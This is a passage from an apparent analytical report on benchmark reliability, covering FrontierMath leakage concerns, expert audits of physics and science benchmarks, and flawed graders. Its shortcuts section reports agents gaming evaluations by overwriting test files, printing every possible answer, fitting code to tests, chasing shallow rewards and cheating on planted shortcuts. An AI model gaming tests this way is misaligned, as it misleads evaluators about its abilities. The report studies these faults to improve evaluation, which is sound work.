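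If the benchmark's creators didn't divide the tasks at random, a second system can help distinguish leakage from a difference in difficulty. Suppose that system A scores 15 points higher on the public tasks than on the held-out ones, and system B, whose developer has never seen either set, scores 12 points higher on the public tasks. Most of A's gap is then probably due to easier public tasks, and only the remaining three points might come from leakage. This correction assumes that the difference in difficulty affects both systems equally.

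Equal scores on public and held-out tasks don't prove that a system's scores are free of contamination. The held-out tasks may have leaked too, or the developer may have trained the model on imitations of the public tasks, which would raise both scores. Procedural generation makes the test much more sensitive, because evaluators can compare published versions of a task with as many new ones as they can run. But the test would still not detect a model that had learned the procedure used to generate the tasks.

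### FrontierMath and OpenAI

Outsiders have difficulty judging a benchmark when one of the competing developers has the answers, as with FrontierMath. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, with problems from more than 60 mathematicians. OpenAI had paid for the work, and the agreement barred Epoch AI from disclosing this without OpenAI's permission. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, it asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only ahead of OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the funding became public only when OpenAI announced its record score in December.

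Epoch AI still hadn't explained who owned the problems or could see them. It later clarified that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI has both the statements and the solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI may test any developer's model and publish the results, but it can't share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Many of the contributing mathematicians hadn't known these terms, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have told them more.

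At first, the main safeguard was OpenAI's promise not to train on the FrontierMath problems, which Epoch AI described as a verbal agreement in a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. On another forum, bruce pointed out in a comment in *bruce's Shortform* that the held-out set did not yet exist, and Epoch AI confirmed in its clarification that it was still finalising the set's 50 problems. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. But a developer with access can benefit without training on the problems, for example by using scores to choose between versions of a model or by collecting more training material on the topics where its model did badly. Outsiders had no way to check whether either had happened.

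Epoch AI later scored the public version of o3 at about 10%, while OpenAI had announced a score of more than 25%. This gap is poor evidence of leakage. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, and that the public o3 was a different model from the one in the announcement. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used a better harness or more computing power, and that the two tests used different sets of problems, 180 in one and 290 in the other.

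The held-out problems provide better evidence. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, originally had 48 private problems. OpenAI has the solutions to 28, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once over two runs, and five of the eight were held out. Its successor, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 10 of the 20 held-out problems (50%) and 5 of the 28 that OpenAI can see (18%). Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* summarises this as "no evidence of over-fitting".

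That conclusion is fair, since leaked answers would have raised the score on the 28 problems OpenAI can see. But the two sets probably aren't equally hard for models. If they were, a gap of 32 points in either direction would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. If the held-out problems are easier, that could hide a modest benefit from access. Epoch AI could check this by publishing the same split for models from developers without access. If those models also score about 32 points higher on the held-out problems, OpenAI's access probably made little difference. None of this can settle the doubts about o3's original score, which OpenAI announced before the held-out set was finished.

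### Why a secret test can still be unfair

A comparison on held-out tasks can still be unfair, because the choice of tasks can favour one system. Keeping the tasks secret prevents any system from benefiting from familiarity with them, but it doesn't change how they were chosen.

Suppose we divide the chemistry benchmark with 80 calculations and 20 mechanism problems at random and hide half. Each half will have about the same four-to-one mix, so System A will score about 72% on both halves and System B about 60%. The leakage test therefore shows no gap for either system, and A's false lead of 12 points remains. In the covariance formula, w is the same for the public and held-out tasks, so the bias is the same too.

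Keeping questions private doesn't remove the bias that comes from filtering them against a model. Humanity's Last Exam drew both its public and private questions from those the filter models had failed to answer correctly, and FrontierScience screened its unreleased questions in the same way as its published ones. If the filter put a model at a disadvantage on the public questions, it did so on the private ones too. Similar scores on the two sets are therefore evidence against leakage, but they don't show that models would rank the same way on a laboratory's own work.

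Secrecy can reduce selection bias indirectly, because a developer that doesn't know a benchmark's mix of topics can't concentrate its training on the most common ones. Keeping only some of the tasks private loses most of this benefit, since the public tasks reveal the mix. A laboratory can get both secrecy and a suitable mix by testing agents on a random sample of problems that its own staff solved last year and haven't published. These tasks come from the population the laboratory cares about, though the sample may be small and someone still has to write a reference answer for each problem.

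### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Keeping problems secret prevents outsiders from checking them for errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were correct. It released the corrected version in June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the final share of problems with errors was 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 of these problems and removed 12. By then, people had been quoting FrontierMath scores for about a year and a half.

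Publishing the FrontierMath problems would probably have exposed some of these errors sooner, because developers and mathematicians would have disputed answers they thought were wrong. It wouldn't have exposed all of them, since checking one problem can take a specialist hours or days. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* summarises Epoch AI's finding that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. The errors therefore did less harm to comparisons between models than to estimates of the share of such problems a model could solve.

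Whether the benefits of secrecy outweigh this drawback depends on the type of task. If a benchmark asks for short answers, a single leaked answer key can ruin it, so there is a strong case for keeping the tasks private. *FrontierMath Erdős* can publish its problems because Lean checks each proof and there is no answer key to leak. Anyone can then examine the problem statements for mistakes. Publishing is safe at least until solutions appear and enter the training data of new models.

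Developers of private benchmarks can also allow some scrutiny while keeping the tasks secret. They can give outside experts confidential access and publish each system's result on every task, labeled by topic. Readers could then reweight the topics, or compare results on the held-out tasks with results on the rest, without seeing the questions. Publishing old tasks as new ones replace them would let outsiders look for errors, but only after people had relied on the scores. For the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI commissioned, even confidential outside review would require the company's written permission.

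## Wrong answer keys, faulty graders and expert audits

Other benchmarks besides FrontierMath also have a large share of faulty problems. In 2026, specialists rechecked several scientific benchmarks and found that many answers marked wrong were right. Scores rose sharply after the corrections. But some specialists rechecked only the questions that one model had failed, which can itself raise that model's score.

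### Three causes of a failed answer

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts failed answers by whether the model, the grader or the benchmark was at fault.

In a model error, the question is well posed and the reference answer is right, but the model's answer is wrong. For example, one question in Humanity's Last Exam concerns a projectile that explodes in flight. In all four attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol applied a centre-of-mass argument to the places where the fragments landed. But the fragments can land at different times, so their landing places don't necessarily show where they all were at any single moment, and the argument needs an extra assumption.

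In a grader error, the model's answer is right but the grader marks it wrong. A question in PHYBench, a benchmark with problems up to olympiad level, asks for the tension in a rope that holds three balls together while a fourth rests on top. If each ball has weight P, the reference answer is √6P/18. Sol answered P/(3√6), which is equal, as multiplying top and bottom by √6 shows. PHYBench's grader measures how much the model's expression must change to become the reference expression, and it gave Sol zero.

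A benchmark error is a defect in a question or its reference answer. Another question in Humanity's Last Exam describes how two observers in relative motion see four stars, and asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between two stars. The reference answer is −√2, but the ratio can't be negative because no cosine is greater than 1. The reviewer traced the mistake to the last line of arithmetic, which should have given 2 − √2, the answer Sol gave.

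Many benchmark errors are omissions. A question in PRISM-Physics asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector but gives no distance or timing data. A question in CritPt, a set of research-level problems, asks for an energy to three decimal places without saying which of two common spin conventions to use, and the choice changes the answer by a factor of four. A model can therefore fail just because it picked the unintended convention, even if its physics is as good as that of a model that passes.

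### Why filtering concentrates faults

Suppose 5 of 100 candidate questions have wrong reference answers, and a filter model solves 80% of the other 95. The filter removes the 76 questions the model solved and keeps the 19 it failed. It also keeps all five questions with wrong reference answers, because a correct answer doesn't match the key. These five questions were 5% of the candidates but are 21% of the 24 that remain.

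If b is the share of candidates that are broken and p is the share of sound questions that the filter model solves, the broken share of the survivors is

b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − p))

A better filter model makes the problem worse. With the same five broken questions, the share of broken questions rises to 51% if the model solves 95% of the sound ones and to 72% if it solves 98%. Expert review helps, but even if the model solves only 80% and reviewers catch four of the five broken questions, one in 20 of the remaining questions is broken, the same rate as before the filter. Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that its filter models had failed, so it is an obvious benchmark to check for a high share of broken questions.

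The formula also applies to questions that a strong model fails on an unfiltered benchmark. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics and kept those that agents could solve. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several wrong, but the physicists who had contributed those problems rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. Against the corrected solutions, all of Astra's answers to those problems were right.

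### The physics audit

In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues published an audit of six physics benchmarks. UGPhysics contains undergraduate exercises, and PHYBench and PRISM-Physics contain harder problems. Experts wrote the questions in the other three: HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark (on the theory of condensed matter, such as magnets and superconductors) and CritPt. The audit covered only text questions with a definite final answer.

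GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were first scored with the original questions and answers, using each benchmark's own grader where possible. The CritPt scores came from Artificial Analysis, which had already published them.

On PHYBench, PRISM-Physics, UGPhysics and HLE-Physics, the reviewers examined only questions that Sol had failed. To find these, the team ran Sol separately, with up to five attempts per question on PHYBench and HLE-Physics and one on the other two. Sol failed 250 of 502 questions. Physics PhD students then classified each failure, using the question, the reference solution, Sol's response and a preliminary AI-written review.

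Two students reviewed each of 196 questions, and one student reviewed each of the other 54. The pairs agreed on 140 questions, or 71%, and a third review settled the rest. In 34 of the 56 disagreements, neither student blamed the model, and they differed only on whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault. In the other 22, they disagreed about whether the model had made a mistake. The final count for these four benchmarks is only 12 model errors, and it could easily be several too low or too high.

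The team deleted the questions with benchmark errors and reran the models on the rest. A language model graded the new answers, using a method adapted from Humanity's Last Exam.

Specialists checked all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and 56 of the 70 in CritPt, regardless of how models had answered them. The team lacked experts for the other 14. The specialists outlined their own approach before reading any reference solution and repaired faulty questions where possible instead of deleting them. CritPt's official answers are not public, so the specialists worked out their own. Each question had one reviewer, who could use AI tools but had to verify the result.

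| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 that Sol failed | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 that Sol failed | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 that Sol failed | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 that Sol failed | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | Unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | 30 | Unknown | 2 |
| Total | | 194 | 95 | 19 |

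Of the 308 errors, 63% were in the benchmarks, 31% were in the grading and 6% were the model's. These totals combine two kinds of count, because the first four rows include only questions that Sol failed, while the last two include faulty questions even if Sol's answer matched the key. Of the 95 grader errors, 88 come from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which grade by fixed rules.

These are the scores before and after the corrections, averaged over four attempts per question, or five for the earlier CritPt scores:

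| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 7.5% → 84.8% | 11.3% → 87.8% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 78.3% → 87.8% | 86.5% → 90.9% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
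| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

On PHYBench, Sol moved from last of the three systems to first. Its new lead over Gemini is one answer in 348, so the two are effectively tied. The disappearance of Sol's earlier 20-point deficit is more important. The original grader had apparently rejected more of Sol's correct answers than of Gemini's, a fault that favoured one system over another.

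Faulty questions can also hide progress. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026), an essay by a co-author of the audit, points out that the newer GPT-6 Astra did no better than Sol's 32% on the original CritPt. If the official key and grader reject many correct answers, a better model has little room to improve its score.

### Did reviewing only failures raise the scores?

Deleting questions that a model failed raises its score whether or not those questions were faulty. On HLE-Physics, Sol averaged 47.3% over 202 questions, or about 95.5 correct answers. If none of those correct answers came from the 86 deleted questions, Sol's score on the remaining 116 would be 82%. Its measured score after the audit was 79%. The same calculation gives about 82% for Claude Fable 5, compared with a measured 76%.

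This calculation is not in the paper, and it is approximate because Ansari and colleagues used separate runs to find the failures and to measure the scores before and after the deletions. But it suggests that deletion alone could account for the whole rise on HLE-Physics. Deleting 86 of Sol's 98 failures at random would have raised its score by about as much. Sol had already passed 104 of the 116 remaining questions in the run used to select questions for review. The corrected score therefore can't confirm that the deleted questions were faulty, and that claim depends on the reviewers' judgements.

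The AI-written preliminary reviews may have influenced those judgements, since a student who reads one first may be more inclined to find fault with a sound question. AI reviews can report errors that aren't there. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) discusses a project that used Claude Opus 5.5 to identify 872 "major errors" in published papers. An astrophysicist checked a few of them, in papers he knew, and found that the AI was mistaken. In one case, the AI had objected to a claim that simulations matched observations. He thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence. These few examples can't establish how often such reviews are wrong.

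Reviewing only one system's failures can also change its rank, even if the reviewers judge every question correctly. Suppose Systems A and B each solve 150 of 180 sound questions, and another 20 questions have wrong keys. Each system matches five of the wrong keys, with no overlap between them, so both score 155 out of 200. Reviewers who examine only A's failures will find and delete 15 of the faulty questions, including the five that B matched. The five that A matched stay in the set because A's answers to them were marked correct. A now scores 155 out of 185, or 84%, and B scores 150 out of 185, or 81%.

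Something similar may have happened on HLE-Physics, where Sol's lead over Fable grew from 0.3 points to 3.0. If each model did equally well on the remaining questions before and after the audit, Sol had received credit for about 4 of the deleted questions and Fable for about 7. That difference would explain most of the new lead, but variation between runs could also explain it.

Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores before and after deletion cover different questions. They reply that Sol often gave a correct solution to a question whose reference answer was wrong, so the deleted questions "are not simply questions the model fails". This is a good answer to the worry that deletion hid Sol's weaknesses, because a corrected key would have given Sol credit on those questions. But they don't report how many of the 86 were like this, and their reply doesn't cover questions too vague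 to have an answer or faulty questions that Sol passed.

Deleting questions explains little of the rise on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. It would have raised Sol's score from 26.5% to about 30% on PHYBench and from 13% to about 18% on PRISM-Physics, far below the measured 90% and 95%. Most of the gain came from better grading, which anyone can check by testing whether two formulas are equal. On UGPhysics, the same calculation gives Sol 101%, which is impossible, so Sol must have earned some credit on the deleted questions in the earlier scoring run.

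CMT-Benchmark provides the best evidence that faulty questions had led to underestimates of models' ability. The specialists reviewed every question, found 30 of the 50 faulty and repaired 29 of them. Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, whereas deleting one question could have raised it to at most 62.2%. The same grader marked the answers before and after, so the change came from the repairs and perhaps some luck between runs. Sol's lead over Fable shrank from 7.5 points to 2.0, so checking every question did not favour Sol here. A repair can make a question easier by drawing attention to an assumption the solver might have missed, although the team tried to add only the information needed for a unique answer.

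The CritPt scores are harder to interpret. Before any repairs to the questions, Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed challenges when the team graded it against the specialists' answers, so badly worded questions can't explain most of the gap from the published 32.3%. Ansari and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in evaluation, but without the official answers they can't tell whether a wrong key or a strict grader caused it. The 14 challenges they left out don't explain it either, because Sol would have scored 66% on the full 70 even if it had failed all of those. Some specialists may also have used AI tools to derive the new answers, and if a tool made the same mistake as Sol, Sol's wrong answer would be marked correct.

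Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problem statements. On Anthropic's corrected version, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% over 16 attempts. This score can't be compared directly with Fable 5's 78.2% on the other corrected version, because the two versions differ in their questions and judges. Anthropic was also testing its own model, but two groups with different interests both found that many of the problem statements needed correction.

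### Humanity's Last Exam and SciCode

FutureHouse, which builds AI for science, conducted the best-known early audit of Humanity's Last Exam. In a July 2025 report cited by Ansari and colleagues, it estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked all 2,500 public questions. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several models then attempted the question, with eight samples, to test whether the answer could be reproduced. A group of internal experts made the decision and accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed repairs for questions that were faulty but fixable, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain "uncertain", for example because the experts disagreed or lacked the specialist knowledge.

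Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect the score, so they don't show that 46% of the benchmark had a wrong question or answer. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many revisions changed the question or answer. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38.0 points on the text-only questions with a revised statement or answer, and by 10.0 points on all the text-only questions. The ratio implies that these revised questions are about 26% of the text-only set. The same calculation for six other models gives between 24% and 29%. These estimates are close to FutureHouse's 30%, although FutureHouse covered only chemistry and biology.

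The share of physics questions found faulty depends on how reviewers treat unclear cases. Ansari and colleagues had no "uncertain" label and found at least 86 of 202 physics questions faulty, or 43%. In HLE-Verified, Zhai and colleagues report that only 30% of the physics questions that failed the first check had clearly valid problem statements, but their reviewers marked most of the others as uncertain, not wrong. Those reviewers would probably have marked some of the 86 as uncertain too.

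Some of the corrections are also open to dispute. One question concerns speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to give the share of pieces that would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because drafting and checking use different routines on the chip and produce slightly different numbers. The reviewers changed the answer to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer might defend the original as a description of what happens on real hardware.

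The revisions raised the scores of the seven models by 8 to 12 points but didn't reverse the order of any two. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 narrowed from 7.1 points to 4.9. The auditors work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, but there is no sign that they favoured their own system. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, less than GPT-5.2.

Faults had a larger effect in SciCode, the set of research programming problems. Most problems have several steps, and a model must pass every step to solve one, so a single bad test can fail an otherwise correct solution. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 65 test problems, regardless of how models had done on them. They dropped one that had no unique answer and classified 262 defects in the rest. Of these, 192 could cause correct work to be rejected, 8 made a test too lenient, and 62 had neither effect.

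Finding most of the 192 faults required specialist knowledge. In one test, answers had to match the reference more precisely than the computer's arithmetic allows. Another test depended on a particular sequence of random numbers, so a correct simulation of the helium atom could fail it. The corrected version checks only whether the average energy is close enough to the known value. In a third problem, a sign error made the reference answer violate a basic mathematical property of rotations.

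After the corrections, the 12 models' shares of whole problems solved rose from 9–27% to 69–92%. ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first place to sixth, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the lead. Seed's original first place was not secure, because it led by only one problem and most scores came from one run. It now trails Sol by eight problems, which is a more substantial gap. Hu and colleagues reviewed their own corrections and acknowledge that this is not the same as an independent blind check.

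Software benchmarks have similar problems, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken.

### Auditing passes as well as failures

A one-sided audit examines only failures, so its corrections can turn failures into passes but never the reverse. TheoPhysEval's contributors rechecked their solutions where Astra seemed to be wrong, but the main text describes no similar recheck where Astra's answers matched the key. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that Astra could solve nearly 90% of the problems when the set was first complete. Its published score with web access is 98%. The corrections may explain some of that increase, but the two figures could also come from different runs or settings. Astra is clearly very good at these problems either way.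 However, it leads Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 92%, by only three problems, so a few errors among the unexamined passes could matter more for that comparison.

Models are sometimes marked correct when they shouldn't be. On the questions in Humanity's Last Exam that later needed a new statement or answer, the models had originally scored between 8% and 20%. Some of those passes were probably deserved, since a repair may only have clarified the wording. But reviewers who looked only at one model's failures would have missed the faults in the questions it passed. In SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's reviewers also looked for tests that accepted incomplete work, and named this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

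A two-sided audit samples passes as well as failures. If the benchmark is small, the simplest approach is to review every question, as the specialists did for CMT-Benchmark. For a larger one, the auditors can divide the questions into those that both systems passed, those that both failed, and those that only one passed. Faults in the last group affect the ranking most directly, so it makes sense to review every question in it. In the example with 20 wrong keys, the auditors would find the five that only A had matched and the five that only B had matched. Deleting those ten questions would leave A and B tied again, at 150 out of 190.

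Reviewing a random sample from the other groups would show how far the scores can be trusted. Ansari and colleagues could have had reviewers check a random 30 of the 104 HLE-Physics questions that Sol passed in the selection run. If the reviewers had found no faults, the fault rate among all 104 would probably be below 10%. If they had found six, about 20 of the passes would be in doubt, and the team would have had good reason to check all 104.

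The reviewers should not know which system wrote an answer or whether the grader accepted it, because either fact could affect how hard they look for a fault. They should also record their own judgement before seeing an AI's review, as OpenAI asked its engineers to do on SWE-Bench Pro. An "uncertain" label, like the one in HLE-Verified, would let reviewers avoid calling an unclear question sound or broken.

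The auditors also need to decide in advance when to repair a question and when to delete it, and apply the same rule whether systems passed or failed the question. Repair is usually better for comparing scores, because it keeps the set of questions almost the same. If a question has to be deleted, publishing every system's result on it would let readers calculate how much the deletion changed each score and the gaps between systems.

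## Shortcuts, and the tests that expose them

An audit of passes can catch wrong answers that the grader accepted, but an agent can also get a correct answer without doing the work the task describes. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, asked an agent which gene identifies endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in a dataset from which they had deleted that gene. The agent noticed that the gene, PECAM1, was missing but still gave it as the answer, calling it "the only option left", and the benchmark marked the answer fully correct.

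A shortcut is a way to get a passing score without using the ability the designers meant to test. Whether something is a shortcut therefore depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. BAISBench tests whether agents can make discoveries from supplied data, so an agent that answers one of its questions from knowledge of textbook biology, without using the data, has taken a shortcut. In a test of textbook biology, the same answer would show the right ability.

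Whether a clue is a shortcut depends on the task. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of medical image questions, treats a visible device or label as a shortcut only if it helps a solver answer without the clinical reasoning about the image that the question is meant to test. The same clue can be proper evidence in one question and irrelevant in another.

### Kinds of shortcut

Guessing is the simplest shortcut. An agent that guesses scores 10% on average when every question has ten options, but almost nothing on the LDL cholesterol problem, where it must pick one of 60 variants and also estimate two numbers.

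An agent can also use cues in the wording or the options. If three options are drinks and one is a metal, the agent may guess the metal without reading the question.

Some agents exploit a weak grader. They might overwrite the test files, print every possible answer, or write code that handles only the cases the tests cover.

Fitting the metric is harder to recognise, because the grader may compute the score correctly. Suppose a task asks for a model that predicts protein stability, and one laboratory measured most of the stable proteins. A model that identifies the laboratory could score well without learning anything about stability. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* that scoring only the final result invites this kind of gaming. Agents can also swap the scientific problem for an easier one. In a surface-physics task from *FrontierPhysics* (2026),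 they chose a nonpolar prism surface instead of the intended basal surface.

Agents have gamed research tasks in several recent studies. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that agents working on open scientific questions often pursued shallow rewards that did not advance the science. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in three artificial machine-learning tasks. In a large majority of the runs in which agents cheated, they named the shortcut or questioned the method. Teaching agents to notice such problems may therefore not be enough to stop them from cheating.

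### Search, recall and permitted databases

Whether brute-force search is a shortcut depends on what the task is meant to test. Suppose the task is to count the ways 32 dominoes can cover a chessboard. A short program will find the answer, 12,988,816. That is a fair solution if the benchmark is meant to test whether agents can get correct counts using a computer, but not if it is meant to test whether they can derive a general formula.

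Asking for the formula doesn't fully prevent shortcuts, because an agent can compute small cases and guess the pattern. For example, straight lines joining every pair of points on a circle divide it into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. Six points give 31, not the 32 that doubling would give. A grader that checked only the first five cases would accept the incorrect doubling formula. Requiring a proof would prevent this.

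A valid mathematical proof can cite a known theorem, but recalling a known result is a shortcut when the task claims to test discovery from data. Suppose an agent receives measurements of planetary orbits and must find how the length of a planet's year depends on its distance from the sun. It could write down Kepler's third law without opening the file. To detect this, the designers could instead simulate circular orbits under a force that weakens with the cube of distance. The year would then grow with the square of the distance rather than its 3/2 power, so Kepler's law would give the wrong answer.

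Task rules also need to distinguish between using a database for analysis and using it to find the answer. Anthropic's BioMysteryBench gives agents anonymised biological data and asks them a hard question about it. According to *Scientific Agents* (2026), the benchmark's rules forbid looking up the original datasets online. Looking up a gene's function in a reference database could be part of the analysis, but finding the source dataset could reveal the answer that the anonymised files were meant to hide. If a permitted database contains the answer, the designers have built a look-up task, even if they didn't intend to.

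### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned concerns like these into a list of 43 checks. They drew on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience of building benchmarks. Most of the checks concern two conditions:

- Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if, and only if, it has the ability being tested.
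- Outcome validity means that the grader passes a response if, and only if, the agent has solved the task.

The PECAM1 question lacks task validity because an agent can answer it without analysing the data. A grader lacks outcome validity if it rejects a correct formula because it is written differently. Both conditions rule out undeserved failures as well as undeserved passes.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, most of them for software and computer use. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

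The best-known case is τ-bench, which simulates customer service. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it. The agent should refuse and leave the booking database as it is. An agent that returns an empty response also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes all of these tasks and scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

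The empty agent fails every task that requires a change to a booking, so its higher total doesn't mean that it is better at customer service than the GPT-4o agent. But anyone who sees only the two totals would wrongly rank it first. Removing the impossible tasks would fix the ranking, but the test would no longer measure whether agents refuse when they should. Requiring the agent to give the rule behind its refusal would keep that part of the test.

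The scoring errors that Zhu and colleagues found vary greatly in size:

| Benchmark | Fault | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the test files | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An empty response passes impossible tasks | 38 points too high |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
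| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unchecked model grader | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

These figures don't all measure the same thing, since the SWE-Lancer figure is what an agent could score by cheating, while the KernelBench figure comes from rechecking code that an earlier study had reported as correct. Even the small errors can involve obvious grading mistakes. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary of the project, describes a WebArena task where the grader accepted "45 + 8 minutes" although the correct answer was 63 minutes.

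### Trying the careless analysis first

A do-nothing agent is a useful baseline for any benchmark because it takes almost no resources to run. On data analysis tasks, it will usually fail simply because it submits no result. A stronger baseline for these tasks is the analysis a hurried researcher would try first.

Li and Ho built the LDL problem so that such an analysis gives a clearly wrong answer. These are the results of several approaches, with the effect and average in mg/dL:

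| Analysis | Variant | Effect | Average LDL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes all the necessary corrections | 42 | 9.96 | 123.09 | Pass |
| Uses the blood tests as they are | 42 | 4.56 | 110.48 | Fail |
| Corrects for statins but not for who attended | 42 | 8.28 | 129.65 | Fail |
| Adds 30 mg/dL for people who report taking statins | 42 | 4.77 | 123.12 | Fail |
| Skips the checks for faulty genetic data | 18 | 13.23 | 123.09 | Fail |

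The uncorrected analysis finds the right variant, so it would have passed a benchmark that scored only the variant. But its estimate of the effect is less than half the true size, because statins have reduced the differences in cholesterol between people.

The agent's files contain the evidence needed to correct each mistake. For 100 of the people who came for the blood test, the files include a second LDL measurement, taken without medication. In the third with the lowest statin use, judged by prescription refills, the two measurements differ by an average of only 0.12 mg/dL. In the third with the highest use, they differ by 37.31, so adding 30 for every statin user can't be right. The files also show the attendance problem, since only 15% of the fifth of people with the lowest initial cholesterol readings came for the blood test, compared with 76% of the highest fifth.

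An estimate of the effect passes if it is within 0.40 of the reference answer. The sound versions of the analysis came within 0.32, and the closest wrong one was off by 0.67. This is good evidence that answers with the mistakes Li and Ho anticipated will fail, but it can't rule out a shortcut that nobody tried, which only their reading of agents' traces might reveal.

### Answering without the question

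If a system can pick the right option without seeing the question, the options must contain useful information. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to choose answers from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not trained on. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro and 34% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Guessing would score about 10% on either. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, it scored 51% without seeing the image or the question.

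Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses. If the model could identify a share s of the answers on MMLU-Pro and guessed among ten options on the rest, its score would be s + (1 − s)/10. Setting this equal to 41% gives s ≈ 34%, so the model could identify the answer from the options alone on about a third of the questions.

Adding wrong options can make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write more of them, increasing the total number of options per question from four to ten. This lowered the expected score for random guessing from 25% to 10%, but the trained model's score rose slightly, from 39% on the original MMLU to 41%. Options written by a language model may differ in style from those written by people, which would help a system tell them apart.

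The experiment shows that the cues exist, but not that ordinary models rely on them. Without the special training, the same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) also argues that success without the question can reflect real knowledge. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of questions correctly on ARC, a school science test, when it saw only the options. The researchers read 180 traces from three other models, which often tried to infer the missing question. The inferred question matched the real one 83% of the time when the models chose correctly and 9% of the time when they chose wrongly.

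Some of the correct answers came from superficial cues. One question asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that releases heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

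*BenchMarker* (2026) uses this distinction to screen questions automatically. Several models see only the options, choose an answer and guess the question, and another model judges whether the guess matches the original. This helps designers find badly written options. But working out a hidden question is still a poor substitute for most scientific work, because researchers don't have a list that contains the answer.

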